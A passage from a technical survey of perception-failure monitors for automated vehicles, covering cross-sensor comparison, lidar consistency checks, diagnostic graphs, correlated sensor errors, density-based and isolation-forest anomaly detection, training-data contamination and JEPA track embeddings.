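Here D is the series of differences, D̂ its reconstruction, z the embedding, c the nearest cluster centre and λ a weight. The reconstruction term keeps the information in the embedding, and the other term pulls the embeddings into compact groups.

A series whose embedding lies far from every cluster centre is a candidate anomaly. The clusters can also help engineers find regular errors. If the camera regularly places distant lorries too close, those cases should gather in one cluster, and an engineer can look at a few of them to find the fault. A monitor that learns from one sensor's tracks would treat the same error as normal behaviour. Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch conclude that the embeddings are well suited to clustering and therefore to anomaly detection, but good clusters alone don't show how many sensor errors the method would catch.

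Subtraction also can't be applied to an object that appears in only one of the lists, which is when a second sensor matters most. Such an object has no difference series, so the monitor must treat the missing track itself as a warning.

Fertig and colleagues (2026) list the need for several sensors as one limitation of existing monitors. Their JEPA-based monitor works with just one, which makes it easier to install but unable to detect a missed object.

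### Two networks on one lidar

Carmakers can get a second estimate without adding a sensor by training two networks in different ways. Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues (2024) call this complementary learning in *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation*. Both of their processing streams classify each lidar point as part of something moving or something static.

The supervised stream learned from human labels. One network assigns each point a class, such as car or building, and another decides whether the point is moving, which the class alone can't settle for a cyclist at a traffic light. The self-supervised stream learned from unlabelled sequences and works in steps:

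1. It removes the ground.
2. It predicts how far each remaining point will move before the next sweep.
3. It subtracts the car's own motion, so that static objects should stay in place.
4. It groups nearby points into clusters and keeps those whose points all move at similar speeds.
5. It regroups the remaining candidates by direction and speed, and calls a group moving if it exceeds 4 km/h.

A drawback of the last step is that a slow pedestrian counts as static, because the limit of 4 km/h (1.1 m/s) is not far below ordinary walking speed.

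Bogdoll and colleagues ran both streams on 20,350 ordinary frames from KITTI, recorded in the same city and with the same type of lidar as the training data. The streams agreed on 95% of the data. The team went through the frames by hand and found that the disagreements exposed real failures. The supervised stream had labelled walking pedestrians and a moving cyclist as static, and a parked car as moving. The self-supervised stream tended to fail when the recording car turned or drove over a speed bump, and it often labelled fast oncoming highway traffic as static.

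Much of the 95% agreement could arise by chance, because most of the points are static. If two models each labelled a random 95% of points static, without looking at the data, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. The comparison also misses errors that both streams make, as in a few scenes where both labelled walking pedestrians as static. Bogdoll and colleagues give examples of failures but don't count them, so the share of disagreements that reflect an error in the supervised network is unknown. The comparison still reduces the workload, because people need to look at only 5% of the data.

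To test the method quantitatively, Bogdoll and colleagues built LidarCODA, a dataset of 1,412 real lidar frames with labelled anomalies. CODA, an earlier dataset, has boxes around unusual objects in camera images, and they transferred those labels to individual lidar points. Across LidarCODA, the disagreements matched the labelled anomalies with a precision of 13.2% and a recall of 26.2%, which gives an F1 score of 17.5%. The F1 score was about 18% on the parts from the ONCE and KITTI datasets and 0.8% on the nuScenes part.

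Bogdoll and colleagues blame the nuScenes result mainly on the change of sensor. Their networks had learned from much denser lidar data, and in the sparse nuScenes sweeps, many small or distant anomalies have few or no points on them. The nuScenes part also has only 71 frames. Even so, the monitor almost stopped working when the lidar changed, which suggests that moving a monitor between vehicle models with different lidars is risky.

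The scores elsewhere are low for two other reasons. Around 80% of the anomalies in CODA are in the category "traffic facility", and if both streams correctly call such an object static, they agree and this counts as a miss. The streams also label only points within 25 m that the front camera can see, so anomalies outside that area count as misses. When Bogdoll and colleagues considered only points that had both a label from their method and an annotation, F1 rose to 53.5% for cyclists and 44.4% for vehicles, but it was zero for animals, of which there were only five. The 17.5% therefore measures how well disagreement about motion finds unusual objects, which is not quite the task the streams were built for.

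### A detection against a forecast

The second estimate can also come from earlier sensor data. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a check designed to detect ghost objects that attackers create by firing laser pulses at a lidar. While a detector processes the current sweep, a separate network called MotionNet predicts the scene at the same moment using only previous sweeps. It outputs a top-down map divided into cells, each labeled with a class such as vehicle, pedestrian, bike or background.

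The monitor lays each detected box over this map and passes the detection if most cells inside the box have the same class as the box. A ghost that appears suddenly has no history, so the forecast shows mostly background where the detector reports a car, and the monitor flags it.

You et al. inserted one ghost, 5 to 8 m ahead of the car, into each of 362 annotated frames from a small ten-scene version of nuScenes. They did this for three kinds of object and two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The table covers only ghosts that the detector reported as real objects.

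| Ghost object | Flagged with PointPillars | Flagged with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (98.6%) | 343 of 349 (98.3%) |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (56.9%) | 75 of 158 (47.5%) |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95.0%) | 157 of 343 (45.8%) |

The headline rate of over 98% therefore applies to cars. The forecast is less accurate for small objects, which affects real ones as well as ghosts. In unaltered scenes, MotionNet gave the right class to more than 80% of the cells inside vehicle boxes but to only 53% to 58% of those inside pedestrian boxes, barely enough for a majority. For cyclists close ahead, it got only 12 of 989 cells right with PointPillars. A majority vote on such a forecast would probably reject real cyclists too, so the 95% in the last row is weak evidence that the method can tell ghost cyclists from real ones.

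Every ghost in the test lasted for a single frame. A ghost that persists becomes part of the history MotionNet uses for its forecasts, and after a few frames the forecast may well include it. You and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has no history either, so this check, like the rule on consistent detections, can raise a false alarm. To be safe, You and colleagues recommend that the car avoid hitting even objects that the monitor flags as possibly fake.

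They expect the check to notice a car that suddenly vanishes from the detections, because the forecast still contains it. They expect it to miss an object that has been hidden from the start, because both estimates come from the same lidar data, and the object never appears there.

### Finding the faulty source

When two sources disagree, a third can show which one is wrong. For example, a car may have separate object lists from its camera, lidar and radar. If the lidar and radar lists agree with each other but not with the camera list, a single camera fault would explain the disagreement. Otherwise, the lidar and radar must both have failed in the same way by coincidence.

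Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They build a *diagnostic graph* that links each test to the possible failures that could make it fail. An algorithm then looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the test results. A probabilistic version allows for unreliable tests by assigning each one a probability of detecting a failure and a probability of raising a false alarm. It then looks for the most likely set of failures.

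They applied the method to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It has object lists from lidar, camera and radar and a fused list made from all three. That gives six pairs of lists, and each pair gets three tests, for a total of 18:

- *Missed or ghost object*: the two lists contain different numbers of objects.
- *Wrong position*: two matched objects are at least 2.5 m apart.
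- *Wrong class*: two matched objects have different classes.

An algorithm matches the objects by minimising the total distance between matched objects. The tests cover only the area that both sensors can observe, and only within 5 m of a drivable lane. Otherwise, a pedestrian in view of only one sensor would cause an alarm even though neither sensor was wrong. The counting test can't detect an error when a list misses a pedestrian but contains a ghost elsewhere, because the number of entries is still correct. In that case the algorithm would match the real pedestrian with the ghost, and the position test would detect the error if they were far enough apart.

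#### How many faults the tests can separate

Two different sets of faults can produce the same test results, and then no algorithm can distinguish them. Antonante and colleagues call a diagnostic graph *κ-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every active fault correctly, provided there are no more than κ of them. Their Apollo graph has 16 possible faults, and the value of κ depends on how far one can trust the tests:

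- If a test fails whenever anything it covers is faulty, κ is 5.
- If a test may also pass when everything it covers is faulty, as when two detectors make the same mistake, κ is 3.
- If a test may pass whenever any fault is present, κ is 0 and there is no guarantee at all.

Antonante and colleagues consider the last kind of test the easiest to build, and they assumed it for the non-probabilistic algorithm in their experiments. When κ is 0, the algorithm can still succeed, but success isn't guaranteed.

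They ran the software in a driving simulator through ten difficult situations, including an overturned lorry and a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle, and compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One rule marks everything that a failed test covers as faulty. The other ranks the sources by reliability (radar, then fusion, lidar and camera) and marks the lower-ranked source in a failed test as faulty.

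| Method | Correct on which faults are active | Correct on whether anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything covered | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method is the best at identifying faults, but only by 0.9 percentage points over the ranking rule. It is the worst of the four at raising an alarm, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. For a monitor that only has to decide whether to record a scene, reacting to any failed test is simpler and works better. The graph is more useful to an engineer who has to find the cause afterwards. Unlike the smallest-set method, the probabilistic method also needs labeled examples. It learned its probabilities from 1,320 simulated examples in which the simulator supplied the true faults.

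In another simulation, a deer crosses the road in front of the car, and the camera software never detects it. The radar does, so the two lists of objects differ, and the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 s before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needs only 1.4 s to stop. The deer then moves from the radar's field of view into the lidar's, and the lidar software misses it too. For a few metres of driving, the camera and lidar lists match because neither contains the deer, and the alarm stops until the deer is back in the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest closing this gap by assuming that an object still exists after it leaves a sensor's view.

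### When both sources make the same mistake

In engineering, a common cause is a single circumstance that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Heavy fog, for example, weakens both cameras and lidars, and two networks trained on the same labelled scenes may both lack examples of deer. Comparing estimates is especially likely to overlook a shared failure when both sources miss an object, because their outputs then agree that nothing is there. If both misplace a car, they can still disagree about its position.

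The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two sources misses a pedestrian with probability p. If the misses are independent, both sources miss the same pedestrian with probability p². In general,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for sources that always miss the same people. The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The covariance of the two misses is P(both miss) − p², and it also equals ρ times their common variance, which is p(1 − p).

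If each source misses 1% of pedestrians, source A misses 1,000 out of 100,000. The monitor can detect one of these misses only if source B finds the pedestrian.

| Correlation ρ | A misses, B finds (monitor can flag) | Both miss (nothing to flag) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 891 | 109 |
| 0.3 | 693 | 307 |
| 0.6 | 396 | 604 |

If the two sources miss pedestrians independently, comparing them reveals 99% of source A's misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the comparison reveals fewer than 40%, and the number of pedestrians missed by both sources is 60 times as high.

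A value of 0.6 is plausible. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small images and measured how often they failed on the same ones. The correlation stayed close to 0.6 even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, because some images are simply hard. A special training method brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the errors still weren't independent. These were academic image sets, not driving data, so the figure for a real camera and lidar could be quite different. The results still support using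 different sensors rather than different networks on one sensor.

The correlation is hard to measure on the road because the monitor's records omit objects that both sources miss. In the last row of the table, A alone misses 396 pedestrians, B alone misses another 396 by symmetry, and both sources find 98,604. An engineer can get these three numbers from the records, but not the number of pedestrians whom both sources miss, which is 604. B missed 396, or 0.4%, of the 99,000 pedestrians whom A found. If the engineer assumes independence, B should also have missed 0.4% of the pedestrians whom A missed, which gives an estimate of about two people instead of 604.

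*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) proposes to estimate the reliability of redundant sensors with a statistical model instead of a reference truth. The example shows that such an estimate can depend heavily on what the model assumes about shared errors. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) allow for dependent errors in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*. They treat perception as a majority vote, which fails when more than half of the sensors make an unacceptable error, and find that test drives can establish the system's reliability if the errors are only weakly dependent. Developers have to show separately that the dependence is weak, using people or better instruments to check what was really there.

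### Looking for missed objects from elsewhere

Two proposals try to make the second estimate differ more from the first. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe FuzzOD, a monitor for automated parking. It compares an object detector's output with a separate estimate of depth and motion in the scene. That estimate doesn't depend on recognising an object's class, so it can reveal a solid obstacle of a kind the detector has never learned. In simulated car parks, the detector usually failed to recognise animals, which were not in its training data, but FuzzOD raised the risk level and another component stopped the car. Esen and Liao give no detection or false-alarm rates.

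Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose taking the second estimate from outside the car. Nearby vehicles and roadside sensors would broadcast the objects they detect, and a monitor would merge these reports into a common picture of the road. A pedestrian in the common picture but not in one car's list would count as a probable miss by that car. Unlike an extra sensor on the car, a roadside camera may have a clear view of someone hidden behind a parked van. The method is still only a concept, with a simulation planned. It can't work on a road with no other vehicles or roadside sensors, and Castelino and colleagues expect real-time fault detection to be a challenge if the monitor runs outside the vehicle.

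### Checking what a scene requires

All of these comparisons concern what is on the road and how it moves. A car can get both right and still misinterpret the situation, for example by braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard or driving over a fire hose because it looks like flat debris. An object state doesn't record what an object means in its surroundings, so two perfect object lists would agree and the monitor would flag nothing.

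*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares a car's behaviour with what a good driver would do, as predicted by a vision-language model, a large network that takes in images or video and answers in text. The model gets 2.5 s of video, cut off before the car's decisive action, and predicts whether the driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then receives a short description of what the car did and checks it against the prediction, using a fixed rule for which actions are compatible. In one example, the model predicts that the car should continue past a stop sign painted on a billboard, but the car brakes to a halt, so the monitor reports an anomaly.

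On 235 artificially generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the video in one step. It flagged 77.3% of the anomalous clips and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the normal ones. A variant with hand-marked decision times had nearly the same overall accuracy. It caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to a harmless object, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous error.

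The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Adejumo and colleagues used the same 235 clips to choose the wording of one instruction from more than 30 versions. The hand-marked variant took a median of 46.9 s to process each clip, so at present the method is suitable for reviewing recordings but too slow to warn a moving car.

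## Fitting distributions of normal object features

Someone has to choose every limit in a hand-written check, such as 8 m/s² for acceleration. Fitting distributions to normal data avoids having to define wrong values by hand. An engineer still picks a few features of each object, such as the volume of its box, its speed or the length of its track, but a program estimates from many recordings how often each value occurs. The monitor then flags objects with improbable values.

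A common way to make the estimate is a *kernel density estimate*, which puts a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ (1/h) K((x − xᵢ)/h)

x₁ to xₙ are the recorded values, K is the standard bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Suppose the recordings contain five cars, at 8, 9, 10, 10 and 12 m/s. With h = 1 m/s, the density is 0.23 at 10 m/s and 0.0009 at 15 m/s, so the wrong speed in the running example looks about 260 times rarer than the right one. With h = 3 m/s, it looks only 3.5 times rarer. The bandwidth matters less with thousands of recordings, but it still affects the estimated density of rare values at the edges, which matter most for monitoring.

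### Learned Observation Assertions

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to self-driving data, though to a slightly different problem from runtime monitoring. Outside companies labelled the team's training scenes and sometimes missed whole vehicles, and the team's expert auditors could not check everything. The team's system, Fixy, ranks possible errors by likelihood so that the auditors can check the most likely ones first.

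Fixy organises the data on three levels:

- An *observation* is one box from one source at one moment. The source may be a human annotator or a lidar-based network.
- A *bundle* holds the observations of one object from different sources at the same moment.
- A *track* is a sequence of bundles over time.

Box volume is a feature of a single observation, agreement about the class is a feature of a bundle, and the number of observations is a feature of a track. Speed comes from the change in position between neighbouring bundles. Fixy fits a kernel density estimate to volume and speed separately for each class, so it compares pedestrians only with other pedestrians. Each feature took fewer than six lines of code to write.

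The score of a track is an average of logarithms:

score = (1/m) Σ ln f(pᵢ)

The pᵢ are the fitted probabilities of the m feature values, and f is an adjustment that depends on the kind of error the auditor is looking for. In the paper's example, human annotators missed a truck less than 25 m from the recording car, but a lidar network detected it. Suppose that it did so in two neighbouring frames, with box volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s, and that these values have probabilities of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. With no adjustment, the score is

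(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = (−0.994 − 0.942 − 1.561) / 3 = −1.17

Dividing by the number of terms makes short and long tracks comparable. The result corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.17) ≈ 0.31 per feature.

In this search, a *high* score indicates an error. If the network reports a perfectly plausible truck and the annotators recorded nothing, they probably missed a real one. The adjustment f therefore sets the probability to zero for every track that includes a human label and leaves the rest unchanged. To find the network's own mistakes, f turns p into 1 − p, so that improbable values score highest. The truck then gets −0.40, while a track with probabilities of 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01 gets −0.16 and ranks above it. (A density can exceed 1, so an implementation has to rescale it before this step.)

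Averaging works better for errors that affect a whole track than for brief ones. Suppose each normal speed entry has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong entry has 0.001. In a track of eight entries, the unadjusted average log probability falls from −1.20 to −1.92, but in a track of forty it falls only to −1.35. A monitor for sudden faults would do better to use the lowest value in the track. Even without averaging, Fixy would miss the wrong speed in the running example because it computes speed from positions, which are correct there.

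#### How many errors it found

Kang and colleagues exhaustively audited one 15-second scene and found 24 objects that the annotators had missed entirely. Fixy ranked 18 of them (75%) among the top ten candidates for their class. The researchers also checked how many of the top ten candidates were real omissions, both in their own data and in a public dataset from Lyft.

| Ranking method | Lyft data | Internal data |
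|---|---|---|
| Fitted distributions (Fixy) | 69% | 76% |
| Hand-written assertion, sorted by the network's confidence | 39% | 71% |
| Hand-written assertion, random order | 32% | 49% |

The advantage over a hand-written rule is large on the Lyft data and small on the internal data. The internal network was trained on audited labels, so its confidence values were more reliable and sorting by confidence already worked well.

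To test Fixy on the network's errors, they took five Lyft scenes and removed everything that hand-written assertions could catch. Of Fixy's top ten remaining candidates, 82% were real errors. Uncertainty sampling, which picks predictions with borderline confidence, reached 42%. It cannot find errors that the network makes confidently, whereas Fixy found some at confidence levels of up to 95%. As with the hand-written assertions, the number of missed errors is unknown.

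Fixy learns from existing object labels but needs no examples marked as errors. Kang and colleagues built it for offline audits, but it would be fast enough for use in a car, since it processes a 15-second scene in under five seconds on one processor core. However, its search for missing objects needs human labels to compare against, which a moving car doesn't have, so only its search for the network's own errors would work there. A ranking also has a top ten even when nothing is wrong, so a monitor would need a threshold that most scenes never reach.

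### Ordinary values in an impossible combination

Adding the logarithms of the features' probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the features are independent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but it can hide an obvious fault.

In a hypothetical town, half the cars drive east and half drive north, each pointing in the direction it travels. The tracker reports a car that moves east while pointing north, which would mean it is sliding sideways. Moving east has a probability of 0.5, and so does pointing north. The average log score is therefore ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as for every normal car, even though this combination never occurs in the data.

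*ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022), which compares 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, calls such cases *dependency anomalies*. It generates artificial ones by keeping each feature's distribution but removing the links between features. Methods that compare a whole sample with its nearest neighbours did best on these anomalies, while methods that treat each feature separately ran fastest.

An engineer can handle the example by adding a feature for the angle between heading and motion. This works well, but someone has to think of the relation first, as with a hand-written rule. Estimating the joint distribution of all features avoids this but needs far more data. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, four features have 10,000 combinations. A track of eight states with four values each has 10³², far more than the 18,253 training tracks that Fertig and colleagues had.

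A simpler model can fill the gaps by assuming a shape for the distribution. A Gaussian mixture, for example, describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Fertig and colleagues fitted one with five clouds to raw tracks and tested it on tracks with an added speed error of about 5 m/s. Given one faulty and one normal track, it gave the faulty one the higher anomaly score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other standard methods reached 52% and 59%. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that raw coordinates depend on where a car is, so identical driving on different streets looks different.

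### Isolation forests and proxy labels

An *isolation forest* looks for unusual samples without estimating a density. It repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the data at a random value until each sample stands alone. Unusual samples tend to separate after few splits. With h as the average number of splits over many such trees, the anomaly score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the number of splits to expect for a dataset of that size. For trees built on 256 samples, c is about 10.2. A sample that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

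Each split uses a single feature, so an unusual combination of ordinary values can take many splits to isolate. *Deep Isolation Forest* first mixes the features by passing the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights, then builds its trees on the outputs. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) applied it to 100 hours of driving on European roads. They cut the recordings into six-second windows and described each by features such as the relative change in the car's speed, the weather, lane keeping and collision risk. Their version therefore scores whole windows rather than individual tracked objects.

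The data had no labelled anomalies to test against, so *proxy labels* took their place. These are rules that mark a window as anomalous if, for example, the speed changes sharply on a wet road or the camera output indicates heavy rain on a dry road. The rules marked 550 windows, about 2% of the data.

| Windows examined | Marked by the proxy rules |
|---|---|
| Top 100 of Deep Isolation Forest | 84 |
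| Top 100 of ordinary isolation forest | 65 |
| 100 random windows | 12 |

Le and colleagues describe the first result as detecting 84% of the proxy anomalies, but it is the share of the top 100 windows that the rules had also marked. If the same 550 windows were the reference, the top 100 contained only 15% of them. The last row is also odd, because 100 random windows should contain about two proxy anomalies if they make up 2% of the data. The rules' thresholds are adjustable, so the two analyses may have used different settings.

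The rules use the same features as the detector, which is a more basic problem. A window with an extreme change of speed satisfies a rule and is also easy to isolate, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. The comparison suggests that mixing features helps, but it can't measure how well the method finds anomalies that no rule covers. The 16 high-scoring windows outside the proxy set could be false alarms, or they could be real anomalies that the rules missed, which would be the most valuable finds.

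Agreement is much weaker when the reference measures something the detector doesn't receive directly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) scored motorway scenes by how badly a network predicted the vehicles' movements, and compared the scores with five measures of danger. The strongest rank correlation was 0.31, with harsh closing on another vehicle. For the shortest time to collision it was −0.24, where −1 would mean the scores always rise as the time shrinks. Unusual movement and danger are evidently only loosely related. The study also discarded every scene in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 m between frames. This makes sense for studying drivers, but catching such jumps is part of a perception monitor's purpose.

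### Asking experts about the highest scores

People can judge flagged cases without proxy rules. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024) did this with drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*. Two networks turned each short driving segment into an embedding, and the segment's anomaly score was the distance from its embedding to the tenth-nearest other embedding. Roughly 15 of about 100,000 segments had exceptionally high scores.

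Two of the highest-scoring segments were errors in the dataset. In one, a vehicle appeared to drive backwards at high speed, and in the other, a single vehicle appeared as two overlapping objects. Sonntag and colleagues left these out of their survey, but they would be the most useful results for a perception monitor.

They then showed 21 developers of automated driving the 15 highest-scoring remaining segments and 10 random ones, as top-down videos. The developers rated most of the random segments as fairly normal, while their ratings of the high-scoring segments were spread almost evenly from "normal" to "very unusual". The method therefore finds stranger segments than random selection does, but even among the most extreme 0.015% of the data, the developers saw nothing special in many segments. About 80% agreed that at least one of the 25 videos showed an edge case, meaning a rare situation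 that needs special attention in the design. Only one video had to qualify for them to agree, and about half named the same one, in which a car crosses several lanes and a solid line to stop on the emergency lane.

The score can be right even when the rating is "normal", because the numbers may differ from the rest of the data in a way that a person watching a video doesn't notice or care about. But somebody has to look at every alarm, and one that an expert considers pointless takes just as much time.

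### When the training data contain the faults

Researchers call faults in the training data *contamination*. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the distribution that a monitor learns as a mixture:

p(x) = (1 − ε) p_normal(x) + ε p_faulty(x)

Here ε is the faulty share of the training data. Suppose a tracker makes 2% of new cars appear about 5 m/s too fast, and the monitor measures how far the speed then drops. A drop of 5 m/s has a density of 0.0001 among correct tracks and 0.4 among faulty ones, which cluster tightly around that value. The monitor learns a density of 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0081, so the drop looks 81 times as common as it would in clean data. If the same 2% of faults were spread evenly over a range of 40 m/s, the factor would be only 6. Errors that repeat in the same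 way are therefore much harder to detect than random ones.

Experiments on other kinds of data show the same effect. When Han and colleagues copied each anomaly up to six times in the training and test data, unsupervised methods' accuracy at ranking anomalies above normal samples fell by a median of 16%. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time series, contaminated 2% to 10% of the training data and found that ordinary detectors then accepted new anomalies as normal if they resembled the contaminating ones.

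Training on human annotations instead of tracker output reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 m out of place in widely used datasets, with fast objects affected most. These errors are systematic because a lidar scans different parts of a scene at different moments while the objects move. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counts 17,371 missing boxes in the training part of KITTI, compared with 5,533 misaligned ones and 829 with the wrong class. Most of the errors concern small objects, so a monitor trained on these labels may flag correct tracks of small objects as anomalies.

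#### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can clean the data before training. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, records how much its reconstruction of each sample fluctuates, and removes samples with unusual fluctuations. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, none of them about driving, this raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal samples. Losing 10% of the tracks used by Fertig and colleagues would remove about 1,800 tracks, probably including many rare but correct ones, and the monitor would then flag similar tracks on the road. The method also discards samples from clean data and works poorly when contamination is heavy. It would probably not remove mistakes that the tracker makes every day, because they aren't rare.

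Other methods handle contamination during training. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) alternates between guessing which samples are anomalous and updating the model, learning from both groups. Patra and Ben Taieb object that such methods often need a lot of computation and require the value of ε in advance. That value is not known for a tracker with unknown faults.

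Their own method leaves the trained model alone and corrects its scores with outside evidence:

corrected normality = s(x) + T(x)/β

The model's original score is s, T is higher when the evidence suggests that a sample is normal, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. For tracks, T could come from a second sensor or from the mismatch between speed and positions. This could expose even a frequent tracker error, as long as the evidence doesn't contain the same error. But poor evidence does harm. In tests on product images with 10% contamination, the correction raised one detector's ranking accuracy from 27% to 63% on one dataset. On another dataset, where the evidence alone achieved only 66%, it lowered a different detector's accuracy from 89% to 69%.

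A few labelled anomalies also improve detection. Han and colleagues found that with just 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods designed for partial labels outperformed the best unsupervised method. But a monitor that uses these labels is no longer label-free, and the labels cover only faults that someone has already recognised.

The remaining option is to have people check the training tracks, using a ranking like Fixy's to direct them to the most likely errors. This is expensive, and people can still miss errors. In Kang and colleagues' data, a commercial labelling company and then the team's own auditors missed a motorcycle that was close to the car but visible between other vehicles for less than a second.

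## Learning track embeddings by self-supervised prediction

A trained encoder compresses each track into a short embedding. It learns from the recordings which relations between positions, speeds and headings to represent. A standard statistical method then measures how unusual the embedding is. This avoids both hand-picking features and estimating the joint distribution of all the numbers in a track. Fertig and colleagues take this approach with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun first described in 2022. They modelled theirs on V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, and T-JEPA, which measures the similarity of trajectories.

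### Predicting embeddings instead of values

An autoencoder learns by reproducing its input, including the noise. If a tracker's positions have a random error of 0.5 m, the network has to store that jitter in the embedding to reproduce the track exactly. Hiding some time steps prevents simple copying, but no network can predict the jitter in a hidden step, so even a perfect prediction of the true position would differ from the tracker's reported position by 0.4 m on average.

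A JEPA also hides some time steps, but it predicts their embeddings instead of their raw values. A learned encoder produces these embeddings, so they can omit unpredictable details such as the jitter and keep the fact that the car is driving straight ahead at 10 m/s.

The evidence that predicting embeddings works better than predicting raw inputs comes mainly from images and video. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) trained the same network to predict either pixels or embeddings. Predicting embeddings raised accuracy from 68.6% to 73.7% at recognising actions and from 73.3% to 74.8% at recognising objects in photographs, but only from 66.0% to 66.2% in a test that depends mostly on motion. Object tracks contain only motion, so this is weak support for using a JEPA on them. Fertig and colleagues compare their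 embeddings with raw tracks but not with an autoencoder's embeddings, so their results don't show whether a JEPA works better than an autoencoder on tracks.

Discarding unpredictable details is also risky for a monitor, because a sensor error is an unpredictable detail. An encoder that had learned to ignore a single odd speed would hide the fault in the running example. Training counteracts this because, in normal traffic, the speed at one step helps to predict the neighbouring steps, so the encoder has to represent it. A jump of 5 m/s should therefore change the embedding, but an error no larger than the everyday jitter may well have no effect on it.

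### One round of training

The program first picks four time steps at random and replaces their values with zeros. It also adds a fifth value to every step, a flag for whether the step is hidden. Without the flag, a hidden step would look like a real state, namely a car standing at the origin with a heading of zero. A faultless version of the running example might look like this after masking:

| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
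|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (m) | 0 | 5 | **0** | 15 | **0** | **0** | 30 | **0** |
| *y* (m) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| *v* (m/s) | 10 | 10 | **0** | 10 | **0** | **0** | 10 | **0** |
| *ψ* (degrees) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| Hidden? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four steps are half of this track but only about a tenth of one that lasts a whole nuScenes scene, so the task is harder for short tracks.

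The *context encoder*, a Transformer, reads the masked track and outputs 32 numbers for every time step. The *predictor* receives this output and, for each hidden step, a learned vector combined with a code for the step's position in the track. It then predicts 32 numbers for each hidden step. Fertig and colleagues keep the predictor small so that the encoder has to do most of the processing.

Meanwhile, the *target encoder*, which has the same structure as the context encoder, reads the complete track. The program keeps only its output for the four hidden steps. This gives 4 × 32 = 128 target numbers, which the predictor should match:

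loss = Σ over hidden steps t of ‖ẑₜ − sg(zₜ)‖₁

Here ẑₜ is the prediction, zₜ is the target, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 loss). With a squared loss, a difference of 4 would count as 16, so a few bad predictions could dominate training. Bardes and colleagues found the L1 loss more stable on video.

The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which makes the training algorithm treat the targets as constants. It adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to match the targets, but doesn't adjust the target encoder to make its output easier to predict. Instead, the target encoder's weights θ̄ follow the context encoder's weights θ as an exponential moving average, a rule that *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) writes out for V-JEPA. With the factor of 0.99 that Fertig and colleagues chose, it is

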